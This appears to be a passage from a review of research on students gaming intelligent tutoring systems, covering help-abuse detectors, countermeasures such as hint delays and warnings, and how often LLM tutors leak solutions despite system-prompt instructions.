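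They used the fastest answer the student ever gave, usually about one second, as the typing time. They estimated the "usual time on a next step" from steps that followed one the student had solved without a bottom-out hint, assuming the student then had little left to reflect on. They used each student's median times instead of averages because students sometimes wander off, and the longest gap in the logs was over 25 minutes.

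Suppose a student typically takes 9 seconds to enter an answer after seeing the bottom-out hint, and can type one in 1 second. The first part is the difference, 8 seconds. If the student then takes 14 seconds on the next step instead of the usual 10, the second part is 4 seconds and the total is 12. Another student, who may have raced through the earlier hints just as fast, answers 3 seconds after the bottom-out hint and takes the usual time on the next step, so the total is 2 seconds.

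Shih and colleagues applied this to logs from an older experiment with the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. Among 18 students who used the ordinary version, those who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.48). Total time on the tutor predicted learning gain much less well (0.23). Another 19 students used a version that made them justify each correct answer by citing a theorem, which let the researchers measure the second part of the thinking time more directly. In that group, the correlation between thinking time and learning gain was 0.41.

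In both groups, thinking time had almost no relationship with pre-test scores, so the result isn't simply due to students who already knew more geometry taking more care. Conscientiousness could still explain it. A student who stops to work out where an answer came from probably also reads the problem properly and checks the arithmetic, and may have learned just as much without the hint. The samples are also small. With 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.77.

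Shih and colleagues also tested whether students changed, by comparing thinking time in the first fifth of each student's work with thinking time over the whole course, for 15 students who had to justify their answers. Those whose thinking time rose tended to learn more. This is a better kind of evidence, because a trait such as conscientiousness should not change much within a course. However, these students had also tended to score higher on the pre-test, so prior knowledge is again a possible explanation. On average, thinking time did not change significantly, so having to cite theorems did not seem to make students think longer about the answers they had taken.

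There is also evidence that students who take answers tend to learn little. Mathews, Mitrovic and Thomson (2008), in *Analysing High-Level Help-Seeking Behaviour in ITSs*, grouped students using two database tutors by how often they used help that revealed much of the solution. The heaviest users learned least. Students who used such help a little or a moderate amount learned fastest, ahead of those who used it least, who seem to have known more to begin with.

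This is compatible with the geometry results, because Mathews and colleagues counted how often students took the answer, while Shih and colleagues measured what students did with it. How often a student takes answers doesn't determine whether they study them or just copy them. The heavy users may also have been the students who found the material hardest, as in the 2004 classroom study. Neither set of results supports the idea that looking at the answer is bad in itself.

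Roll, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, studied help use on individual steps rather than comparing one student with another. They followed 38 high-school students through two months with the Geometry Cognitive Tutor and checked whether the way a student used help on one step predicted success on later steps that needed the same skill. Hints helped most when the student had a medium level of skill.

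This might be because a hint such as "The radius is half the diameter" is useful to a student who knows what a diameter is but has forgotten the relationship. It does little for a student who has never understood either word, and nothing for one who could have done the step anyway. The step-by-step method also reduces the problem of conscientiousness, since the same student meets some steps at low skill and others at medium skill. It doesn't fully settle whether the help caused the learning, because students still chose when to ask, presumably on the steps that gave them trouble.

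If hints do little for students with low skill, it is harder to tell how much of the harm in harmful gaming comes from the gaming itself. These students click past explanations on the steps they understand least, but reading the explanations might not have taught them much either. They may have failed to learn partly because they skipped the explanations and partly because the hints required knowledge they lacked. Only an experiment that changes how students use the hints, or what the hints contain, can separate the two causes.

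## How tutoring systems detect help abuse

To detect students who click through hints, researchers have tried to combine the speed of a click with the software's data about the student and the step, because speed alone can mislead. Flagging any student who opens the next hint within a second could catch a lot of this clicking, but it would also flag students who recognise a hint from an earlier problem.

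### What the logs contain

A tutoring system records each click and entry with its time. A detector can use these records to calculate how long each hint stayed on the screen, how many hint levels the student opened, how many errors the student made beforehand, and how often the student got the same skill wrong on earlier problems. In a Cognitive Tutor, the detector can also use the knowledge-tracing estimate of the student's skill.

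The estimate is useful because a quick answer from a student who has done ten similar steps correctly probably reflects fluency, while the same answer from a beginner is probably a guess. But gaming can distort the estimate. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge-tracing models tend to perform worse when students game, especially when they guess at random. A student who picks the right option from a menu by luck gets the same credit as one who worked it out, and a detector that relies on the estimate may then fail to flag the student's next few quick answers.

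### Rules for good help-seeking

There are two main ways to build a detector, and Baker dates the first example of each to 2004. Aleven and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Cognitive Tutors check a student's algebra or geometry against if-then rules, a method called model tracing, and Aleven and colleagues applied it to how students use help. The final version has about 80 rules, some for sensible actions and others for errors, including help abuse, help avoidance and careless attempts at an answer.

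Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues set out the advice behind the rules in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*. Students should take enough time to read problems and hints. They should ask for help if a step is unfamiliar, if they have no clear idea what to do, or if they have made an error they can't fix. A student who half remembers a theorem should look it up in the tutor's glossary, while one who is lost should ask for a hint about the step. At most points, the rules allow several actions.

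The triangle example shows how a rule works. The first hint, "The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees", has ten words, so at four words a second it takes about 2.5 seconds to read. The student clicks "Next" after half a second. In simplified form, the relevant rule is:

*If a hint is on the screen, and the student asks for the next hint, and less time has passed than it takes to read the first one, then the request is help abuse.*

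All three conditions hold, so the software flags the click. After ten seconds the third condition would fail, and the same click would be acceptable. Whether the student later gets the step right doesn't affect the result.

Other rules depend on the student's estimated skill. If the student ignores the hints and immediately types 115, the rules treat the attempt as careless when the estimate is low but allow it when the estimate is high, even though the answer is wrong.

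The first version lacked this exception and required students to take their time before every attempt. The researchers then found in the logs that quick actions on steps where students were already skilled were associated with large learning gains, so they revised the hand-written rules to allow quick attempts on such steps, within limits such as the number of errors the student had already made there.

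The evidence that the model detects something important comes mainly from test scores. In a classroom study that Roll and colleagues report, it classified 17% of students' actions as errors, and students with more errors improved less between the pre-test and post-test (a correlation of -0.42). Koedinger and colleagues add that this relationship was not entirely stable across data sets. Even where it holds, it doesn't show how often the model is right when it flags an action. Students who don't care about geometry may rush through hints and also learn little, so the model could identify the right students while misjudging many of their actions.

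### Training a detector on classroom observations

Baker's group had recorded which students gamed and how often, but had not labelled individual clicks. The group therefore used a statistical model called a latent response model to infer whether each action was gaming, based on the observed totals.

The model first gives each action a score by adding up features of the action, each multiplied by a weight:

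Score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + ...

The detector counts an action as gaming if its score is above a threshold, then calculates the percentage of each student's actions that were gaming. Suppose it counts 10 of a student's 200 actions as gaming, or 5%, and observers saw the student gaming in one of eight observations, or 12.5%. Training searches for the features and weights that make the two percentages agree as closely as possible across all students. Because each student is observed only a few times, the method needs many students.

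In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues started with 26 basic features, such as how long an action took, which part of the interface it involved and how many errors the student had previously made on the skill. The model could also use the square of a feature or the product of two. A product lets a quick action count for more when the student has made many errors on that skill.

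They measured accuracy with A′ (pronounced "A prime"). If the detector receives one student who gamed and one who did not, A′ is the probability that it correctly identifies which is which. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. They trained the model to find only the harmful gamers. The table shows how well it distinguished them from students the observers never saw gaming, and from harmless gamers:

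| Trained on | Tested on | Harmful gamers vs non-gamers | Harmful vs harmless gamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterplots, 2003 students | The same | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Scatterplots, 2003 students | Scatterplots, 2004 students | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Scatterplots, 2004 students | Scatterplots, 2003 students | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Scatterplots, 2004 students | Geometry, 2004 students | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Geometry, 2004 students | Scatterplots, 2004 students | 0.53 | 0.41 |
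| Both lessons, 2004 students | Scatterplots, 2003 students | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The detector worked reasonably well on new students but did little better than guessing on a new lesson. The test on new students was fairly demanding, because the 2004 students gamed 88% more often than the 2003 students, and the observers had seen students teaching each other new ways to game.

This is surprising because gaming looked much the same to the observers in both lessons. The best predictors were also similar. They included several quick actions in a row in the scatterplot lesson, and several very brief help requests or very quick errors in a row in the geometry lesson. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may be making the same choice in both lessons, but that differences between the interfaces change the details the model relies on. Even more surprisingly, the detector trained on both lessons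 (last row of the table) failed on the 2003 students, although training on scatterplots alone had worked for them. The combined model had probably fitted some peculiarities of the 2004 students.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2008) later reported a detector that transferred to new lessons as well as new students, though the lessons belonged to the same family of tutors.

### Hand-written and machine-learned detectors compared

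The results for the two original detectors are hard to compare because one is a correlation with learning and the other is an A′ value, and the two groups were detecting somewhat different things. Paquette, Baker and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models* (2015) by testing newer detectors of both kinds on the same data.

The researchers began with logs from 59 students who had used an algebra tutor for a year. An expert read 10,397 short extracts, each with at least five actions and 20 seconds of work, and judged that 6.8% contained gaming. The researchers then interviewed the expert and watched her work to find out how she decided. They turned her reasoning into 13 patterns of two to four actions. In one, a student gives a wrong answer, then quickly enters the same answer in a different step, where it is also wrong.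 The hand-written detector flags any extract that matches at least one pattern.

For the machine-learned detectors, software generated many new patterns from the same components, such as "guess" and "same answer", and kept those that best predicted the expert's labels. One detector mainly used these patterns, another counted how often each component occurred, and a third used both the patterns and the counts.

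Paquette and colleagues measured agreement with human experts by kappa, which is 0 if the detector agrees with the expert no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. They tested the detectors without any retraining on the scatterplot lesson and on ASSISTments:

| Detector | Algebra tutor (original data) | Scatterplot lesson | ASSISTments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
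| Machine-learned, patterns | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Machine-learned, counts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Machine-learned, combined | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Machine learning improved detection on the original data but not on other systems. Paquette and colleagues suggest that the machine-learned detectors fitted the algebra tutor too closely. They also found that the hand-written detector performed more consistently. Its kappa was 0.23 on a sample of ASSISTments extracts of typical length, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 for the other detectors.

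That sample contained only 18 extracts with gaming, so a few different judgements could have changed the result considerably. In the larger ASSISTments sample in the table, the hand-written detector performed about as well as two of the others. The hand-written rules seem to have done no worse than the other detectors when moved to a new system, but the evidence does not show that they were clearly better. All four detectors did worse on ASSISTments, whose problems have a different structure.

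The experts also disagreed with each other, so these scores should not be judged against a perfect 1. When two experts read the same scatterplot extracts, one found gaming in 29 and the other in 33, but both found it in only 19. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.6.

The hand-written detectors are easier to interpret than the machine-learned ones. If a teacher asks why the software flagged a student, it can show the rule and the clicks that matched it. The latent response model can only offer a sum of weighted features, some of them squared or multiplied together, and the training data contain no judgement of that particular click to check this explanation against. The machine-learned detector based on counts is simpler, with only six features, each of which a teacher could understand, but it was also the least accurate by kappa.

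### False alarms

Suppose a student needs the radius of a circle with a diameter of 93. She knows the radius is half the diameter and works out 46.5 on paper, but she isn't sure of her arithmetic. She clicks through the four hints at half a second each, sees 46.5 in the last one, and types it in.

A student who has already worked out the answer when she reaches the last hint looks the same in the log as one who copied it. The rule about reading time flags all three of her clicks on "Next". The exception for skilled students doesn't apply, because it covers quick answers and not quick requests for hints. Shih and colleagues used a pause after the last hint as a sign of learning, but she has no reason to pause over a number she has already worked out.

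Her history is more informative. One of the strongest signs of harmful gaming in the geometry lesson was a series of help requests on skills the student had often got wrong, but she usually gets this skill right. The latent response model also adds up her behaviour over the whole lesson, so three suspicious clicks among 200 would raise her gaming rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. Mistakes of this kind matter less when a detector assesses a whole lesson than when it responds to every click.

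This isn't a false alarm under LearnLab's need-based definition of help abuse, because she didn't need the hints, but it would be under a definition based on thinking, because she had already done the thinking. She could have typed 46.5 and let the tutor mark it. A Cognitive Tutor penalizes a wrong first answer no more than a hint request, so advice to try the answer first would be useful to her, while a warning about skipping explanations would not address the problem.

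False alarms can easily outnumber correct detections because gaming is uncommon. Out of 1,000 extracts like those from the algebra tutor, about 68 would contain gaming. Suppose a detector catches half of these (34) and wrongly flags 8% of the other 932 (75). Its kappa would be 0.33, the same as the hand-written detector's, but about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A more cautious detector could have the same kappa by flagging 27 extracts, 17 of them correctly, but it would miss three-quarters of the gaming. These error rates are invented, but they show that a designer can't tell from kappa alone which kind of detector they have.

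A detector that outputs scores has an advantage because its designer can raise the threshold if false alarms do more harm than missed cases. The hand-written detector that Paquette and colleagues tested outputs only yes or no.

The lesson can also cause false alarms. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* applied a previously validated detector to experiments with an algebra tutor and found no association between the gaming it detected and learning. The paper suggests that differences in context were responsible. If the first two hints on a step only repeat the question, for instance, almost everyone will skip them, and a detector with a fixed time limit will flag almost the whole class.

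Their solution borrows from exam statistics, where a correct answer to a hard question counts for more than one to an easy question. The new model compares each student's behaviour with what is normal in the same context, so skipping a hint that everyone skips is weak evidence about the student. But if most of a class really is gaming a badly designed step, the model will treat this as normal, which makes it better suited to finding unusual students than bad lessons.

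A detector that works well may become unreliable as the tutor changes. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues note that designers change a tutor's interface, how it assesses students and the format of its logs, and ask whether a detector can still be trusted a decade later.

### Classifying chat messages

When an assistant withholds answers, the record consists mostly of messages. A detector has to classify each student message as answer-seeking, meaning that the student wants the solution, or learning-oriented, meaning that the student wants to understand it. Researchers can test this classifier the same way as a gaming detector, by having people label a sample of messages and calculating how well its labels agree with theirs.

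Some messages are easier to interpret than clicks. A student who writes "just tell me the third angle" has said what they want, and one who asks why the angles add up to 180 degrees probably wants an explanation. "Is it 65?" is harder to interpret. The student may have done the subtraction and want to check it, like the student with the circle, but if the previous two messages were "Is it 115?" and "Is it 35?", the student is more likely to be guessing and checking. The classifier therefore needs the earlier messages, just as the expert who read the algebra logs needed several actions in a row.

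False alarms would also make up a smaller share of flags if answer-seeking were more common in chat than gaming is in tutoring systems. Suppose 400 of 1,000 messages were answer-seeking. A classifier with the error rates used above, which catches half the cases and wrongly flags 8% of the rest, would flag 200 messages correctly and 48 wrongly. About four in five flags would be right, compared with one in three for the algebra extracts. A classifier's accuracy with one group of students may therefore be a poor guide to how far a teacher can trust its flags with another.

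Baker and colleagues warned that a gaming detector would quickly stop working if the tutor's response gave students a reason to learn how to fool the detector. A student can get around a rule about reading time by waiting two more seconds before each click. In a chat, the student can ask for the solution as if they wanted to understand it, and a classifier that relies on wording may then label the request learning-oriented.

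## Countermeasures in tutoring systems and how students responded

Designers have tried to stop help abuse by removing answers, delaying hints, warning students and giving them extra work. In 2004, Baker and colleagues predicted that students might respond to each redesign by finding a new way to game the tutor, leading to an arms race. They also predicted that a change applied to everyone could make the tutor worse for most of the class, because only a minority of students gamed. They thought that gaming might just be a symptom of a student's general approach to the tutor. If so, a measure could reduce gaming without improving learning.

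### Removing the answer

By 2004, designers had built some lessons without bottom-out hints, so a student who clicked to the end of the hints still had to work out the answer. Baker and colleagues noted that nobody had conclusively shown what effect this had. Omitting these hints could leave some students stuck.

*The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) reports a much later trial of a more drastic form of the idea. Students worked on the same 218 algebra problems over nine half-hour sessions, using one of two versions of ASSISTments. In the immediate version, they could open three hints per problem, the last of which gave the solution, and could keep entering answers until one was right. In the delayed version, they could enter only one answer per problem and saw no hints or marks until the end of the problem set, so they could neither abuse help nor guess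 and check during the set.

The researchers wanted to know whether the delayed version helped students who would otherwise have gamed. They could observe gaming only in the immediate version, so they estimated who in the delayed group would have done it. They ran Paquette and colleagues' hand-written detector on the logs from the immediate version, then worked out how gaming was related to information collected before the trial, such as state maths scores and maths anxiety. They used this relationship to predict a gaming tendency for each student in the delayed group, and compared post-test scores between the two groups for students with similar tendencies. Random assignment makes this approach reasonable because both groups should contain a similar mix of students.

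*Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, a longer paper by the same group, covers 1,976 students and also includes two algebra games. It estimates the effect of the delayed version, compared with the immediate one, as:

Effect on post-test score = −0.10 + (0.10 × gaming tendency)

A gaming tendency of 0 is average, and a student with a tendency of 1 has about 2.7 times the average odds of gaming in any 20-second period. The average student did slightly worse with delayed help (−0.10 standard deviations), and a student with a tendency of 1 did equally well with either version. A student with a tendency of 1.5 would have gained 0.05 standard deviations from delayed help, but only about 5% of students had a tendency above 1.

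Vanacore and colleagues conclude that delayed help may benefit students who game. Their estimates point that way, but the benefit is very small and applies to few students. In the immediate version, a student with a gaming tendency of 1 scored about 0.51 standard deviations below an otherwise similar student with an average tendency. The delayed version reduced this gap to 0.41, but only because the average student did worse.

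The trial can't show what would happen if designers removed only the bottom-out hint, because the delayed version also removed the earlier hints and the marking. Students couldn't get stuck either, since a wrong answer still let them move on, so a student who only wanted to finish could have typed anything.

### Making students wait

A milder measure is to make students wait between hints, and some designs enforce a two-second pause. In the triangle example, the student who clicks through would then spend two seconds on each of the first two hints instead of half a second, and would finish in 10 seconds instead of 7. The student who reads the hints would not notice the pause and would still take 30 seconds, three times as long as the student who clicks through.

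A longer pause changes students' incentives more. If each hint took ten seconds to appear, clicking through all three would take 37 seconds. A student in a hurry would then do better to guess when the answer was one of a few options or when the software showed whether a guess was too high or too low.

Designers can instead set a minimum time before the first hint, counted from when the step appears. A student who has already thought for a minute can then get help at once, whereas a pause after each request would delay that student too. But the software can't detect whether a student is thinking or just waiting for the button to work.

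Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, note that the Cognitive Tutors, then in hundreds of schools, already paused before giving the bottom-out hint. They knew of no research on whether such delays worked, so they tested one in a calculus tutor. They randomly assigned 33 students to the ordinary version and 27 to a version that asked them not to request help unless they really needed it, told them to expect a substantial delay, and made them wait ten seconds for each requested hint.

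Both versions also gave proactive help without this delay. When a student selected an unfinished step or made an error, the tutor offered this help at random about half the time. All the students read a printed tutorial for about 45 minutes, took a 28-question pre-test, worked through the same five problems and then took a similar test.

Students who used the ordinary version asked for help 22.8 times on average, compared with 7.4 times for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

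This result is surprising because, across both groups, students who asked for less help scored higher on the post-test. Pre-test scores alone accounted for 41% of the variation in post-test scores, and adding the number of help requests raised this to 61%. If asking for help had caused most of this difference, cutting requests by two-thirds should have raised scores noticeably. More likely, much of the relationship arose because students who found the problems hard asked for more help. The proactive hints may also have replaced some of the hints students no longer requested.

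The weaker students may have benefited. Among the 28 students who scored 18 or less on the pre-test, those who had to wait gained 4.9 points out of 28, and those who did not gained 1.8. Murray and VanLehn suggest that stronger students already asked for help only when they needed it, so the changes made little difference to them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.099), with only 14 students in each group. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of asking students not to overuse help.

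A few students got help without requesting it by selecting a step, cancelling it and selecting it again until the tutor gave them a proactive hint. If each selection had an independent 50% chance of producing a hint, this would take two selections on average, which is probably much faster than waiting ten seconds.

Murray and VanLehn compare this trick to making frivolous errors in a tutor that gives help after errors. In the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which gives a hint after two incorrect steps in a row, a student could enter two nonsense answers to get one. Delaying requested hints therefore works only if the tutor takes at least as long to give the same hints unasked.

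### Hints after every error

Proactive help can also be worse than help on request for students who don't try to exploit it. In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan compared the two in ASSISTments. Each of 72 middle-school students worked on two algebra topics in one class period, with hints on request for one topic and an automatic hint after every error for the other. The researchers randomised which came first and which topic had which kind of hint.

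Among the 61 students who completed both topics, scores rose by 14 percentage points with hints on request and by 4 points with automatic hints (p = 0.04). The students who most often reached the bottom-out hint gained 11 points when they controlled the hints and lost 1 point when hints were automatic. If these students had only been copying answers, losing control of the hints should not have reduced their gains much. Some of them were probably using the answers to learn, as Shih and colleagues proposed.

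The students had used ASSISTments with hints on request all year, so the automatic hints may have confused them at first. Automatic hints might do better over a longer period, but this experiment gives designers little reason to switch to them to prevent abuse.

### Extra exercises from a cartoon dog

In 2004, Baker and colleagues recommended that tutors detect gaming as it happens and respond only to the students who do it. Two years later, *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* tested this approach by adding a cartoon dog called Scooter the Tutor to a Cognitive Tutor. Scooter looked happy when students worked properly and unhappy when the software detected gaming. It also gave students extra exercises on the material they had skipped, so copying an answer saved less time.

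Observers saw 33% of students gaming the system in the ordinary version and 18% in the version with Scooter (p = 0.07). On average, students with Scooter learned no more than the others. But those who received the most extra exercises gained 46 points between the pre-test and post-test, while comparable students who gamed without getting the exercises gained 20.

That difference is large, but the comparison is not randomised. Students received many exercises because of how they behaved during the lesson, and the researchers looked for similar students in the ordinary version. Suppose 30 out of every 100 students would game in the ordinary version, and half of them would stop if the dog, Scooter, looked unhappy. The students who received the most exercises would then mainly be the 15 who kept gaming. The comparison group would include both kinds of student, because nothing discouraged them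 from gaming. If the two kinds learn at different rates, the two groups' gains would differ even if the exercises had no effect. A fairer test would identify students who game and then randomly choose half of them to receive the exercises.

The lack of an overall gain is also hard to interpret. If a third of the students with Scooter had gained an extra 26 points and the rest had learned the normal amount, the average would have been about 9 points higher. The study may have been too small to detect that difference, or some of the other students may have learned slightly less.

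Vanacore and colleagues say that Scooter significantly reduced gaming and improved learning, but the reduction in gaming just misses the usual threshold for significance, and the improvement in learning depends on the non-randomised comparison. Extra practice on skipped material is still a sensible response to gaming because it gives students another chance to do the steps they avoided.

### Teaching students to use help

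Aleven, Roll and colleagues built the Help Tutor to improve students' habits instead of restricting the hints. They based it on their rules for good help-seeking and added it to the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. If a student opened the next hint before there was time to read the last one, for instance, the software displayed a message about it. Some students also received lessons on how to use help.

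The change in how students used help lasted for months, but their test scores did not improve. This makes it less likely that bad help use explains most of the earlier correlation between help-seeking errors and poor learning.

The change in behaviour may also have been too small to affect learning. Students who received the lessons and feedback spent only about four seconds longer on each hint than other students. That might be enough time to finish reading a hint, but reading more carefully probably wouldn't help the weakest students much, because they benefit less from hints and have the most reason to skip to the answer.

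### Warnings and a visible record

In *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Walonoski and Heffernan (2006) tried two kinds of feedback in ASSISTments. The first was a pop-up message. One version appeared after a student had opened the bottom-out hint on three steps, and the other after a student had given three wrong answers in a row on each of three steps. The researchers worded the messages to avoid accusing anyone.

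The message about hints appeared 1,664 times, and 88% of the time the student's next action was to ask for another hint. The message about guessing appeared 2,262 times, and 92% of the time the next action was another answer. Students paid slightly more attention to the first message they received, but 71% still asked for a hint after a first message about hints, and 78% still entered an answer after a first message about guessing.

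Walonoski and Heffernan conclude that students almost totally ignored the message about guessing. These figures don't quite show that, because a student who stops to think will also enter an answer next. About 45% of the answers entered straight after the message were correct. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, and the researchers did not report whether students paused before answering. The evidence that students ignored the message about hints is stronger, although some students may have needed the next hint.

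The second kind of feedback was a timeline at the top of the screen, visible to both the student and the teacher. Each action added a coloured point, with green for a correct answer, yellow for a hint, and red for a wrong answer or a bottom-out hint. A student who clicked through hints on every step would produce a regular pattern of yellow points followed by a drop to red. Walonoski and Heffernan hoped that students would behave better because someone might be watching, and that the timeline would not start an arms race because it did not change how the tutor worked.

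They evaluated the messages and timeline together. Some students used ASSISTments with both for between one and five sessions and then without them, while others did the reverse. The researchers gave each student a gaming score, using the same rules that triggered the pop-ups:

| Group | Students | Gaming score per day before the switch | After the switch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on, then off | 70 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 78% |
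| Feedback off, then on | 57 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 71% |

Walonoski and Heffernan emphasise that the gaming score fell by more points in the group that started to receive feedback (4.5, against 2.8). The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08), and that group's score had more room to fall because it started much higher. In percentage terms, gaming fell slightly more among the students who lost the feedback. The part of the score that measured guessing fell almost to zero in both groups, so something other than the feedback probably changed at the same time, perhaps the problems the students were working on.

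Walonoski and Heffernan suggest that students learned not to game while the feedback was on and kept the habit after it was turned off. That could explain a score that stayed at 3.6, but not why the score fell so much further. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because teachers influenced which classes had the timeline. Walonoski (2006) reports in *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that some teachers asked for the timeline in classes that were supposed to go without it.

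The teachers' enthusiasm is some evidence that the timeline was useful. Eight of the ten teachers surveyed strongly agreed that it would help them assess students' progress, and most expected it to reduce excessive guessing and hint use. A teacher who sees a long run of red can find out whether the student is gaming the system or confused. But Walonoski and Heffernan did not measure whether students learned more.

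The timeline could also discourage sensible use of help. A student who reads all the hints, still can't do the step and opens the bottom-out hint gets a red point, but could avoid it by asking a neighbour for the answer. Baker and colleagues had proposed a similar tool in 2004, an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading. They recognised that students might then work at appearing to try, which would be a new form of gaming.

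### Turning the lesson into a game

If students game the system because lessons are frustrating, more enjoyable lessons might remove their reason for doing so. Vanacore and colleagues' trial used two games in which students learn algebra by moving symbols around. In From Here to There!, the student drags the parts of an expression until it matches a target. In DragonBox, the student must get a box containing a dragon alone on one side of the screen, which is equivalent to solving for x. DragonBox begins with pictures and gradually introduces numbers and algebraic symbols.

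The researchers expected both games to help students who tended to game. The table shows the estimated effects on post-test scores, in standard deviations, compared with the immediate version of ASSISTments:

| Version | Low gaming tendency (−1) | Average (0) | High (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed hints and marking | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| From Here to There! | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| DragonBox | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

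From Here to There! seems to have suited the students who were least likely to game. DragonBox probably helped students in general. Its estimated effect is larger for students who were more likely to game, but the evidence for this difference is weak, so it may have helped everyone equally.

Vanacore and colleagues suggest that From Here to There! frustrated some students because its goals were abstract and it did not explain in advance how it would score them. This fits the earlier finding that students game more in confusing lessons. However, the two games differ in many ways, and the trial did not test any of these features separately.

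Vanacore and colleagues report a more encouraging result from an experiment by Richey and colleagues (2021), which compared a game with an equivalent non-game lesson. Students who played the game gamed the system less and learned more, and the reduction in gaming statistically accounted for all of the difference in learning. The game also had characters and a story, so something else, such as greater interest in the problems, could have caused both improvements. Still, the experiment shows that a redesign can reduce gaming and improve learning at the same time.

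### The arms race and the rest of the class

The history of the hint ladder supports the prediction of an arms race. According to Baker and colleagues, designers introduced the ladder to replace a button that gave the answer on demand, partly because students overused the button. Students then clicked through the ladder, so designers added delays. A few of Murray and VanLehn's students got around a delay by triggering the tutor's automatic help. Another version of that tutor already modeled how each student used help, partly to catch such tricks.

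These steps happened over more than a decade in different tutors, and no single class went through all of them. Murray and VanLehn saw only a few instances of the new trick, and most of the students they tried to dissuade seem to have just asked for less help. But their students worked only five problems. Students who use a tutor all year have more time to discover tricks and teach them to each other, as observers saw students do in Cognitive Tutor classes, so short experiments probably underestimate how much students adapt.

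Students also don't need to invent a new trick if they can ignore the countermeasure, as many seem to have done with the pop-up about hints. An arms race is more likely when a measure blocks the quick route to the answer.

The prediction of harm to the majority depends on how many students game. Baker and colleagues claimed that only a minority do. Vanacore and colleagues' detector flagged 94% of the students in the immediate version at least once over the nine sessions, but some of those flags were probably false alarms, and only 9% of the students gamed in at least a tenth of the 20-second periods. A measure against frequent gaming therefore still targets a small part of the class.

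Whether such a measure harms other students depends on what it takes away. Removing hints and marking until the end of a problem set made the average student do slightly worse, and may have helped about one student in twenty very slightly. Murray and VanLehn found no overall harm from a ten-second delay. At 7.4 requests per student, the delay added only about 74 seconds of waiting, and total time on the tutor did not differ significantly between the groups.

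Targeted measures can also affect students who don't game. In Walonoski's study, 19% of students received the pop-up about hints and 31% the one about guessing. The year before, observers in classes had seen only 8 of 145 students gaming, or about 6%. The observers must have missed some gaming, and the two groups of students were different, but the simple rules behind the pop-ups probably flagged many students who were just finding the problems hard. Extra exercises assigned by mistake would be a bigger burden than a mistaken pop-up, which takes a few seconds and perhaps irritates the student, so a tutor that responds as Scooter did needs a more accurate detector.

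Baker later described many of the earlier interventions as disruptive, and his group began testing lessons redesigned to remove the features associated with gaming. Clearer hints and less confusing problems would also help students who never game, and the redesign adds no new restriction for students to get around.

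## How a chatbot is made to withhold a solution

In a tutoring system, ordinary program code controls when the answer appears, so a student can't see the third hint before opening the first two, whatever they type. A chatbot has no such barrier, because the language model that can work out the answer also writes the replies. Designers can instruct the model to withhold the solution, limit the information it receives, check its replies or train it to behave differently, and they can combine these methods.

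### An instruction in the system prompt

The simplest method is to instruct the chatbot, in its system prompt, to withhold the solution. ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems with questions and hints, started out this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote the instructions with teachers and other specialists, and used a system prompt so that it could learn quickly from students' feedback. It accepted that study mode would sometimes behave inconsistently, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

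Some inconsistency is expected. The rule makes the model less likely to state the solution but doesn't prevent it, because the model also responds to the student's messages, which can raise that likelihood.

In *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) set up ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, as a maths tutor. The prompt contained the correct solution and described the tutor as a gentle person who dislikes giving direct answers. They report that ChatGPT revealed the solution 66% of the time, an early and much-quoted figure.

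*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) says that ChatGPT revealed the solution in 66% of interactions. Macina and colleagues link that figure to an evaluation in which three experts each rated 50 single replies rather than whole conversations. In whole conversations with a simulated student, ChatGPT stated the final answer before the student reached it in 16% of cases within five turns and 32% within ten.

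These figures can't all measure the same thing. If each reply had a 66% chance of stating the final answer, two replies would disclose it in 88% of conversations (1 − 0.34²). The raters probably also counted replies that gave away the method or most of the working. The 66% is useful as history, but the 32% is a better estimate of how often that tutor gave the final answer.

Later models did not clearly do better. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) tested several as tutors on harder maths problems, with a simulated student who was not trying to trick them. GPT-4o leaked the solution in 35% of conversations and DeepSeek V3 in 47%. Among Qwen2.5 models, the rate was 29% with 7 billion parameters and 61% with 72 billion. Larger models may leak more partly because they more often have a correct solution to give. All these models date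 from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions to withhold a solution more reliably.

A tutor can also give away most of a solution without stating it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that some of their models broke a problem into steps as small as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to do the work for the student. In the triangle example, with angles of 40 and 75 degrees, a tutor that asks "What is 180 − 115?" withholds the answer but leaves the student only a subtraction.

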